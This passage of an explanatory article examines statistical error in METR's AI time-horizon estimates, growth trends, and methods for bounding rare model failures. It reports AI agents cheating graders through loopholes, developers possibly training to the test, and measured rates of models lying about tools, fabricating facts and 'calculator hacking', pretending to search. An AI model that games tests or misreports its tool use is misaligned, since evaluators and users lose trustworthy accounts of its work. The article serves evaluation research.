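Most reasonable changes to the analysis leave METR's estimates inside the published intervals, but this is weak reassurance because correcting for bias would move the interval as well as the estimate. If noise in the human times lengthened every bootstrap result for Opus 4.6 by the same proportion as it lengthened the headline figure, the corrected interval would run from about 3 to 42 hours.

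The interval also leaves out the effect of the software that runs the tests. In January, METR compared its old and new testing software on the same tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes on the old software to 164 on the new, while OpenAI o3's fell from 94 to 78. Part of these differences is noise between runs, but o3 and GPT-4o scored higher on the old software by more than chance would explain.

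Adding more long tasks narrows the interval. METR reports that when it increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the interval's upper end for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. As with benchmark scores, comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than estimates of individual horizons. Even so, METR advises against caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

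### Scoring attempts that cheat

An AI agent sometimes passes a task by exploiting a loophole in the grader instead of doing the work. When METR built its current suite, it changed or removed some tasks, partly because they were easy to cheat on in this way. Evaluators can count any remaining cases as successes, count them as failures or discard them, and this choice can change the estimated time horizon as much as any of the errors above.

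In a hypothetical example, a model succeeds honestly on 40% of its attempts at 12-hour tasks, fails on 40% and cheats on 20%. Its success rate is 60% if evaluators count the cheating as success, 40% if they count it as failure and 50% if they discard those attempts. Curves with a slope of 0.6 through these three points give 50% time horizons of about 24, 6 and 12 hours, respectively.

The bootstrap doesn't include this uncertainty either, since every redraw uses the same scoring rule. Discarding the cheating attempts assumes that the model would have solved those tasks as often as the rest. If it cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve, the result will be too high. Counting cheating as failure gives the best estimate of how often the model completes the work legitimately under the test's conditions, though it may understate what the model could do without a loophole to exploit.

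### A flat stretch in the middle of the scale

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using results from 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. They replaced log t in the formula with a curve, f(log t), that can bend but never falls, and estimated a single f for all the AI models. In a second version, they also let each task's difficulty vary around f, with part of that variation shared by tasks in the same family.

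They found that a task's difficulty for AI barely increases as its length goes from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

To test whether the extra flexibility was worthwhile, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Both versions did better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures of accuracy. METR had tried flexible curves before, but it fitted a separate one for each AI model and saw no improvement.

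Most of the gain came from models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for these models are outside METR's original 95% intervals, so the error from the curve was larger than the sampling error METR reported. For the strongest models, the new curves and the logistic one almost coincide, so the finding is little help in judging whether 12 hours is right for Opus 4.6.

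The analysis also scores each AI model's ability from its results across all the tasks. After rescaling, these scores are almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to METR's horizons than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons are. METR's figures may therefore measure relative ability well even where they poorly estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

### The dispute over 80% horizons

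An 80% horizon is more relevant than a 50% one to anyone who wants to rely on a model, but METR reads both from the same two-parameter curve rather than measuring the 80% horizon separately. METR points out that a model's 80% horizon can therefore fall when the model improves on very long tasks, because the better results flatten the curve.

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary greatly in how hard they are for AI. In his statistical model, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. He therefore distinguished the *typical* 80% horizon, the length at which a model solves a task of average difficulty 80% of the time, from the *marginal* 80% horizon, the length at which it solves 80% of attempts at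 randomly chosen tasks.

Suppose a third of the tasks of some length are of average difficulty, a third are easier and a third are harder. A model that solves the average ones 80% of the time might solve the easier ones 98% of the time and the harder ones 25%, for an overall rate of 68%. The harder tasks lower the rate by more than the easier ones can raise it, so the marginal 80% horizon must be shorter than the 80% horizon for tasks of average difficulty. The two definitions give the same 50% horizon, because the easier tasks then raise the rate as much as the harder ones lower it. For example, rates of 92%, 50% and 8% average 50%.

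Moss estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR's published figure was 15 minutes, which Moss took to be roughly the typical horizon. He considered the marginal horizon the one that matters in practice.

Thomas Kwa, one of the main developers of METR's method, replied that its curve is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits it to every attempt at every task, so the unusually hard tasks already lower the observed success rates and flatten the curve. Moss conceded that he had been wrong to equate METR's figure with the typical horizon, but he doubted that it matched the marginal one either. A statistician who works with METR had also estimated marginal 80% horizons, and his were about twice as long as METR's.

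He suggested that the difference arose because Moss's model uses a single figure for the spread in difficulty and includes tasks whose human times are only estimated. If so, errors in those estimates, which are concentrated among the longest tasks, would make the model's predictions too pessimistic for short tasks as well. Nguyen and Fithian's second version lets the spread vary with task length.

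A result in METR's March note is also evidence against a tenfold error. One of METR's alternatives to the logistic curve fits short line segments to the success rates of tasks of similar length, without separating average tasks from hard ones, so it estimates the marginal horizon fairly directly. It gave Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes, before any correction for noise, compared with about 70 from the logistic curve. The true value is still uncertain. Other curves gave up to twice METR's figure, and SIMEX raised it by a further 9%, but most of these adjustments lengthen the 80% horizon.

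Time horizons at higher levels of reliability can't be measured yet. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than the current suite contains in total. Fewer than 1% of those tasks would have to be faulty. If 2% of the tasks at every length were impossible to pass, no model could succeed more than 98% of the time, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

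### The longer task suite

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the 228-task suite as nearly saturated. On 20 November 2026, METR published results from longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates public models for abilities that could speed up AI research. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the old suite, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review.

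*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The figure is second-hand and has no uncertainty interval. If it means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, the old suite could not have measured it reliably. With a slope of 0.6, such a model would still succeed 54% of the time on a 30-hour task, so its 50% point would be extrapolated. Longer tasks replace that extrapolation with data and should also make the estimate less sensitive to a few failures on easy tasks.

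They don't guarantee that the curve has the right shape. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may not keep rising steadily with task length beyond the old range, and could flatten again or rise steeply. The human times may also become less accurate, because timing people on week-long tasks is expensive, and METR already relied on estimates for most tasks of eight hours or more.

Horizons from different task suites are also hard to compare. When METR moved from its original 170 tasks to the current 228, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. If so, the two suites measure slightly different quantities. Comparing a work week for Astra with 12 hours for Opus 4.6 therefore requires results for both models on the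 same tasks.

The open-ended tasks show how much a horizon depends on the kind of work. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, as Newsroom America reports. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had already found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks than for software tasks. It also cautioned that the meaning of a horizon of months is unclear, because the tasks it used at the time were self-contained, whereas most projects of that length involve working with other people.

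## Which errors change a trend

Forecasters usually care less about any one model's time horizon than about how fast horizons grow. METR estimates the growth rate by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. An error in the horizons can raise or lower the line, which shifts every predicted date by the same amount, or change its slope, which makes forecasts worse the further ahead they reach.

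### Errors that leave the slope alone

Let h be the horizon at time t, and D the doubling time. Under steady exponential growth,

log₂ h = a + t/D

where a is the logarithm of the horizon at the start. If every measured horizon is k times the true one, the measured line is

log₂(kh) = a + log₂ k + t/D

If measurements overstate every model's time horizon by the same factor k, the line of log₂ horizon against time is higher by log₂ k, but its slope is still 1/D, where D is the doubling time. The true horizon therefore reaches any given length D × log₂ k later than the measured line predicts.

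ErnestScribbler estimates that the people METR timed could differ enough from the right comparison group to change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. With a doubling time of 4 months, that would move the predicted dates by 4 × log₂ 2.3, or 4.8 months. With a doubling time of 7 months, it would move them by 8.4 months. The shift is the same for a one-day horizon as for a one-year horizon.

METR relied on this property when it introduced time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years. It predicted that in under a decade AI agents would complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks, even if the absolute measurements were off by a factor of 10. At that pace, horizons grow by a factor of 10 in 23 months (3.3 doublings). A delay of that length can fit within a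 ten-year limit but would make a forecast for next year wrong.

Moss likewise calls the tenfold gap between his two definitions of the 80% horizon "just a level-shift". In one scenario where he assumes faster-than-exponential growth, switching definitions moves the expected date of a 125-year horizon only from June 2030 to April 2031.

### Errors that grow with capability

Suppose measured horizons double three times in a year, an eightfold rise with a doubling time of 4 months. If the first horizon is right but the last should be 30% lower, the true rise is 8 × 0.7 = 5.6-fold. That is 2.49 doublings, so the true doubling time is 12/2.49 = 4.8 months. An overstatement of this size is plausible, since the alternative curves in METR's March note lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

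The next table compares the two errors for a measured horizon that starts at 1 hour and doubles every 4 months. In the last column, the overstatement keeps growing at the same rate each year.

| Months from the start | Measured horizon | True horizon, if every measurement is 2.3 times too long | True horizon, if the overstatement grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0.4 hours | 1 hour |
| 12 | 8 hours | 3.5 hours | 5.6 hours |
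| 24 | 64 hours | 28 hours | 31 hours |
| 36 | 512 hours | 223 hours | 176 hours |

The constant error has a larger effect than the growing error for the first 28 months and a smaller effect after that. It delays the 512-hour horizon by 4.8 months, while the growing error delays it by 7.5 months.

With more than two models, the effect depends on which horizons are wrong. Let eᵢ be the error in the base-2 logarithm of model i's horizon, tᵢ its release date and t̄ the average release date. For a line fitted by least squares,

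error in slope = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)eᵢ / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

If all the errors are equal, the sum in the numerator is zero and the trend does not change. Errors in the earliest and latest models change the trend most, because those models are furthest from the average date. For example, suppose five models, one every three months, have measured horizons that double every 4 months. If only the last horizon is wrong and should be 30% lower, the corrected doubling time is 4.6 months. With thirteen models over three years, the same error in the last one changes the doubling time only from 4.0 to 4.1 months.

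METR's switch to its current task suite in January 2026 is a real example of such a tilt. The new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for recent models. The measured rise from the first version of GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 was 54-fold on the old suite and 91-fold on the new one. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new estimate is inside the old 95% interval, but this is weak evidence that the change of tasks was harmless. As METR points out, the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share most of theirs.

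Developers could also make the measured trend steeper by training models for the test. *How to game the METR plot* observes that METR's data had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range that contained the horizons of 2025's leading models. The tasks' topics were public, so a developer could train on similar material, perhaps unintentionally, and only the newest models would benefit. One commenter replied that the case for exponential growth also rests on the preceding six years and on similar trends in other datasets. This is a good defence of the long-run trend but provides little evidence about growth over the last year, because overstating a few recent horizons would barely change a six-year line.

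### The November 2026 reanalysis

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, posted on LessWrong on 29 November 2026, tests how much of the trend depends on the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty from failed attempts, averages based on only a few people, and tasks with only estimated times, then carried it through to the horizons and the doubling time.

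Some of these changes moved the horizons considerably, but none of them moved the doubling time by as much as 10%. A 4-month doubling time, for example, would stay between 3.6 and 4.4 months.

The difference makes sense if most errors in the human times affect old and new models similarly. Counting failed attempts lengthened models' horizons by broadly similar proportions, from 28% to 47%. Even if the oldest models had the smallest increase and the newest the largest, three years of 4-month doublings would become 9.2 doublings instead of 9, which shortens the doubling time by only 2%.

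METR's own correction for random noise in the human times looks more likely to change the trend, because it cut the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 36%. If the overstatement built up steadily over three years, removing it would lengthen a 4-month doubling time to 4.3 months, a change of 8%. If it built up within one year, the doubling time would rise to 5.1 months, a change of 27%. An error of this size therefore affects trends over several years less than it affects the most recent stretch.

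METR may have timed stronger engineers on harder tasks. If so, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, because stronger engineers finish faster. The newest models' horizons depend most on those tasks, so those horizons would also be too short, and true growth would be faster than measured. In the eightfold example, if the last horizon should be 40% longer, the doubling time is 3.4 months instead of 4. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and asked METR for the data needed to do so.

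### Which models to include

The doubling time also depends on where the trend line starts. These are METR's January estimates for different starting years, with 95% intervals where METR gives them:

| Models since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, current suite | Growth per year, current suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
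| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

(For models from before 2023, METR reused the old horizons in the current-suite estimate.)

On the current suite, the interval for models since 2023 excludes both 196 and 89. Every bootstrap redraw uses the same models and the same starting date, so the interval covers the uncertainty in one trend line but not the uncertainty about which models belong on it.

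Starting from a 5-hour horizon, about that of Opus 4.5, the three doubling times predict horizons of 18, 35 and 87 hours after a year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee notes that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The employee adds that their own forecasts, only a month old, already felt "much too conservative".

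The newest point on the chart is a risky basis for concluding that the trend has sped up. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for the previous leader, which was only two months older. But the estimate's uncertainty interval was so wide that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact, Lee concludes.

Short windows also make trend estimates noisier in general. If new models appear at a steady rate and scatter randomly around the line, halving the window makes the standard error of the slope about 2.8 times as large. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 to date. METR's January estimate for 2024 onwards, which included later models such as Opus 4.5, was 109 days on the same suite, shorter than both.

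If the growth rate changed partway through a long window, the fitted line averages the old rate with the new one. Analysts therefore need a reason other than the fit itself to think that a break occurred. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues for a break in 2024, which METR's original report had already suggested based on six data points. The post links the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from feedback, and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. If so, even a correct estimate of growth since 2024 would predict later growth poorly.

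In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist finds that different companies' progress sped up at different times on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, around the arrival of models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR reported in November that AI assistance had made Anthropic's progress very roughly twice as fast, though Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may instead have had the same one-off speed-up as OpenAI, only later. The data for each company are too sparse for the timing of the speed-ups to show what caused them. But after a one-off speed-up the trend would be straight,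 whereas it would bend upwards if AI kept accelerating its own development.

Newsroom America reports that METR's November 2026 update, which used longer tasks, found some capabilities still growing exponentially. The outlet gives the doubling time on the earlier plot as four months, or about 122 days. That is close to the 131 days METR found in January for models since 2023, and much shorter than the 196 days for the whole period. Any difference between the old and new plots calls for caution, because in January new tasks alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth.

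### Exponential or faster

Fitting a straight line on a logarithmic scale assumes that time horizons grow exponentially. Moss fitted four shapes for the growth of AI ability over time to METR's data: a straight line, two curves that bend upwards and one that levels off. For all four, the average squared error between the predicted probability of success on a task and the actual result was 0.067. Their estimates for the past were close but their forecasts differed widely, so he concluded that a forecast depends heavily on which shape the forecaster found plausible beforehand.

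Thomas Kwa of METR replied that Moss had left out the models from 2019 to 2022, and that some of the shapes would probably fit that period badly. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly upward-bending curve would fit best. When Moss added the older models, the four shapes still fitted almost equally well, but none captured a visible change of pace in the earlier data.

Evaluators can't yet measure horizons precisely enough to distinguish these shapes. For example, a line might rise by nine doublings in three years, while a curve with the same start and end dips below it by a factor of 1.4 in the middle. Three years after the data end, the curve is 16 times higher than the line. Within the data, however, the two differ by at most a factor of 1.4, and the intervals around measured horizons commonly extend a factor of two in either direction.

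An uneven measuring scale can also make steady progress look like a change in growth. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Leading models went from a horizon of about 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 40 minutes with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Even if ability had risen at a constant rate, horizons would have grown unusually fast during that period and more slowly afterwards. Some of the speed-up after 2023 may therefore come from the scale. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth that METR observed.

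Other measures of the horizon can grow faster by construction. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which an AI model is more reliable than the people METR timed. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. If both success curves are logistic, with log-odds of a − b log t for the AI and a′ − b′ log t for people, they cross where

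log t = (a − a′)/(b − b′)

As the slopes b and b′ approach each other, the crossing point moves towards infinity, even if the 50% horizon grows at a steady rate. The 1.9 months is therefore not evidence that METR's own measure is about to accelerate. The new measure also relies on human failure rates, and people often failed METR's tasks for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

### Company data on real work

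In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam challenges forecasts based on METR's chart by comparing them with data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI agents doing research tasks inside the companies. The agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam had adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations of METR's trend gave 80% horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

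Naam accepts that some gap was to be expected, because METR times generally skilled programmers and a specialist might work up to ten times faster. He adds that exponential growth would soon close even a 100-fold gap. A constant 33-fold gap would be an error in level, equal to about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. More seriously, he claims that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the benchmark trend gives the wrong growth rate for real work as well as the wrong level.

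But four months is a very short window, in which the benchmark trend predicts only about one doubling. OpenAI's figures for a longer period, March to October, look different. *Research acceleration* (2026), the November update, reports that agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The table adds the horizons obtained by drawing METR's logistic curve through the two success rates at each date, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale.

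| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

In this rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Agents improved so much on long tasks that the curve of success rate against task length became flatter, which holds down the 80% horizon. Naam's estimate of slow growth and a fast-rising trend can therefore both be right, at different levels of reliability. The 80% values are less certain than the 50% values because they are extrapolated to tasks much shorter than two hours, and their agreement with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck.

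Naam's figure of 33 also compares OpenAI's data with an extrapolation, not with a METR measurement. The last model on the METR chart he uses, Claude Mythos Preview from early 2026, had an 80% horizon of 4 hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The gap is still large, especially since OpenAI's data cover later months.

Other evidence supports his view that benchmarks overstate what the agents can do. METR's agents get no human help, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

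Trends in company data also contain errors because the tasks change from month to month. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models. Suppose agents succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks and 30% of everything else. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to two fifths, overall success rises from about 40% to about 50% with no improvement in the agents. If researchers respond to better agents by giving them harder work, success could stay flat while ability rises. Giving each new model the same set of real tasks would remove this error, but researchers may no longer be doing those tasks.

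## Failures too rare to appear in a test

Most of the estimates discussed so far come from tests that record both successes and failures. A safety test often records no failures, and evaluators then need to know how high the failure rate could still be. A rate too low to show up in a few thousand trials can mean thousands of failures a day once millions of people use the model.

### The bound from a clean test

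Suppose a model goes through n independent trials and has the same probability p of failing each one. (Examples without a named source are again hypothetical.) The chance that it never fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n log(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

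p ≈ 3/n

(The Clopper-Pearson interval, which is two-sided, gives 3.7/n.)

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, or 0.1%. If the model then answers 10 million queries a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures a day. The true rate could be zero, but a test without failures doesn't rule out a rate high enough to matter. A model that fails once in 10,000 queries would fail 1,000 times a day at that volume, yet it has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in the test would raise the bound to 4.7/n, or 0.16%.

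The chance of at least one failure in N uses is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The table applies both formulas to a model that answers 10 million queries a day and fails as often as the bound allows.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | Average failures per day | Chance of at least one failure in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | Over 99.99% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | Over 99.99% |
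| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 | Over 99.99% |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 10% |

To be 95% confident that a model will average no more than one failure over its next N uses, evaluators need 3N trials without a failure. Supporting a bound of one failure in ten million uses therefore takes 30 million such trials, and a model used ten million times a day could still average one failure a day.

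### What the bound assumes

In the 3/n formula, n is the number of independent trials. Suppose the 3,000 trials were 30 prompts with 100 answers each. If the model either always or never fails on a given prompt, the test contains only 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

The formula also holds only if the trials are random draws from the conditions of real use. Suppose 1% of real queries come in very long conversations, and the test included none. The failure rate in those conversations could be anything up to 100%, so the bound on the overall rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. More trials without long conversations can't bring the bound below 1%. People who want a model to misbehave make the mismatch worse, because they search for queries that cause failures instead of drawing them at random.

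The bound also loosens if the grader misses failures, rising from 3/n to 6/n if it catches only half of them. False alarms can make the estimated rate too high, since they can outnumber real failures when failures are rare. For a failure rate of one in ten million, the chance that one of these assumptions is wrong is probably far larger than the rate itself.

Evaluators who can't run 30 million trials need more information from each one. A failure rate of one in 100,000 could come from rare queries on which the model nearly always fails, or from ordinary queries on which it fails very occasionally. Repeating the same 3,000 queries many times would eventually reveal the occasional failures, but it would miss the rare queries unless the 3,000 happened to include one. The methods below differ in which kind of failure they can measure.

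### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A query can have a substantial chance of causing a failure even if it hasn't caused one yet. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures this chance for each query in a small test and uses the highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger deployment.

They first estimate each query's failure probability p, either from many answers to the query or from the probability that the model assigns to one particular failing answer. They convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

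log(share of queries with a score of at least ψ) = aψ + b

To forecast the riskiest of n queries, Jones and colleagues set the share to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert it back to a probability. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which is a straight line on this scale.

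Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1 in 100 have a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in magnitude by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be 2.67 for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 and 1.78 for the riskiest 1 in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries is therefore forecast to fail 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the worst query in the test.

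Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the highest value they measured. The method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250.

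Most forecasts were much closer than the average suggests. About 72% were within a factor of ten of the measured value, as were 86% of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. Some of the rest must have missed by a factor of thousands. These were probably cases where both probabilities were tiny, since the average gap between forecast and measurement was less than 0.02. The forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so their errors were more often on the cautious side.

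These tests measured the chance that a model would write one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling. The chance of any harmful answer is higher and harder to measure. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a keyword. Their forecasts of the highest failure probability were off by 0.17 on average, and were right 75% of the time about whether it would exceed one half.

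The same fitted line can forecast the chance of at least one failure in a whole deployment. If query i fails with probability pᵢ, that chance is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure across many queries can be high even if the chance of failure on each query is low. Forecasts of this overall chance based on 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

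A line through ten points depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test, and the published forecasts have no uncertainty intervals. The test may also be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the line is straight. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 queries to 10 million requires four. They expect the method to work at larger scales, but nobody can confirm this without generating the queries. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so the errors they measured don't reflect any change in what users ask.

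### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Measuring a low failure probability takes many samples, even for a single query. If a query causes a failure one time in 10,000, an evaluator who samples 500 answers has a 95% chance of seeing no failures. *Importance sampling* draws the answers from a substitute model that fails more often, then corrects the estimate for the substitution. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to harmful answers.

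They sample k answers from the substitute, and a judge model marks each as harmful (h = 1) or not (h = 0). They then compute

estimated rate = (1/k) Σ hᵢ × P(answer i)/Q(answer i)

P is the probability that the target model gives a given answer, and Q is the probability that the substitute does. An answer appears in the sample at rate Q and has weight P/Q each time, so on average it contributes P, the same as if the target had produced the sample.

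Suppose the substitute fails half the time, and each failing answer is 5,000 times as likely to come from the substitute as from the target. A sample of 500 answers from the substitute will contain about 250 failures. Each counts as 1/5,000 of a failure, so the target's estimated failure rate is about 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 4% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need 5 million answers for the same precision.

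The method works less well if the substitute fails in different ways from the target. Suppose half of the target's failures are of a kind that the substitute produces only once in 100,000 answers. A sample of 500 will miss that kind 99.5% of the time, and the estimate will be about half the true rate. In the other 0.5% of samples, a single such answer will push the estimate to about 100 times the true rate. The estimate is correct on average over many samples, but an evaluator who draws only one is unlikely to get a value near that average. The usual standard error would not reveal the problem, because it is calculated only from the answers in the sample.

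Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the substitute close to the target. They mix the target's own probabilities into the substitute's, so the substitute can still give any answer the target can, and they choose the mixture that best matches the target's failures on a tenth of the queries.

The researchers tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests, comparing estimates from 1,000 substitute answers with direct sampling of 10,000 answers per request. Most estimates were close to the direct ones. They report that the method generally needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

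Direct sampling is itself imprecise at such rates. Ten failures in 10,000 answers give a 95% interval of 0.05% to 0.18%, so agreement with the direct estimate can confirm a rate of 0.1% only to within a factor of about two. The comparison also excludes requests that produced no failures in 10,000 answers. By the 3/n formula, zero failures in that many answers rules out only rates above 0.03%. Some of the published estimates are far lower, down to 5 in a trillion, and direct sampling can't check them.

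The direct samples also show that testing each request only once can miss many failures. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when each request was asked once and the most likely token was chosen at every step. After 10,000 random samples per request, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer was 74% for Llama and 64% for Qwen. The judge may account for part of this rise, because wrongly flagging one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce at least one false hit on 63% of requests.

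Even an accurate failure rate applies to only one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues estimated rates for 25 paraphrases of each request and found that rewording could change the rate by several orders of magnitude, in one case from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. They therefore split 7,725 paraphrases at random and used 30% of them to predict the highest failure probability among the rest. The predictions were reliable, but entirely new requests would be a harder test, because paraphrases of the same request could appear in both groups.

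The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on a model they can reach only through a company's interface. Angell and colleagues have also tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering.

### Simulating a deployment

Neither of these methods shows what real users will ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) starts from real conversations instead. OpenAI researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and a grader checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in that way once released. After release, the researchers run the same grader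 on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series. It reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and that the largest errors were roughly ten times greater. The table gives some of the rates for GPT-5.4 per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search.

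| Behaviour | Previous model's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools, which no one could have predicted from the previous model's rate. But it underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21. If the simulation had about 200,000 replies, matching the number of conversations sampled from the previous model, its calculator hacking forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 came from about three cases. The 95% interval for that count extends only to 4.4 per 100,000, so sampling error can't explain the underestimate.

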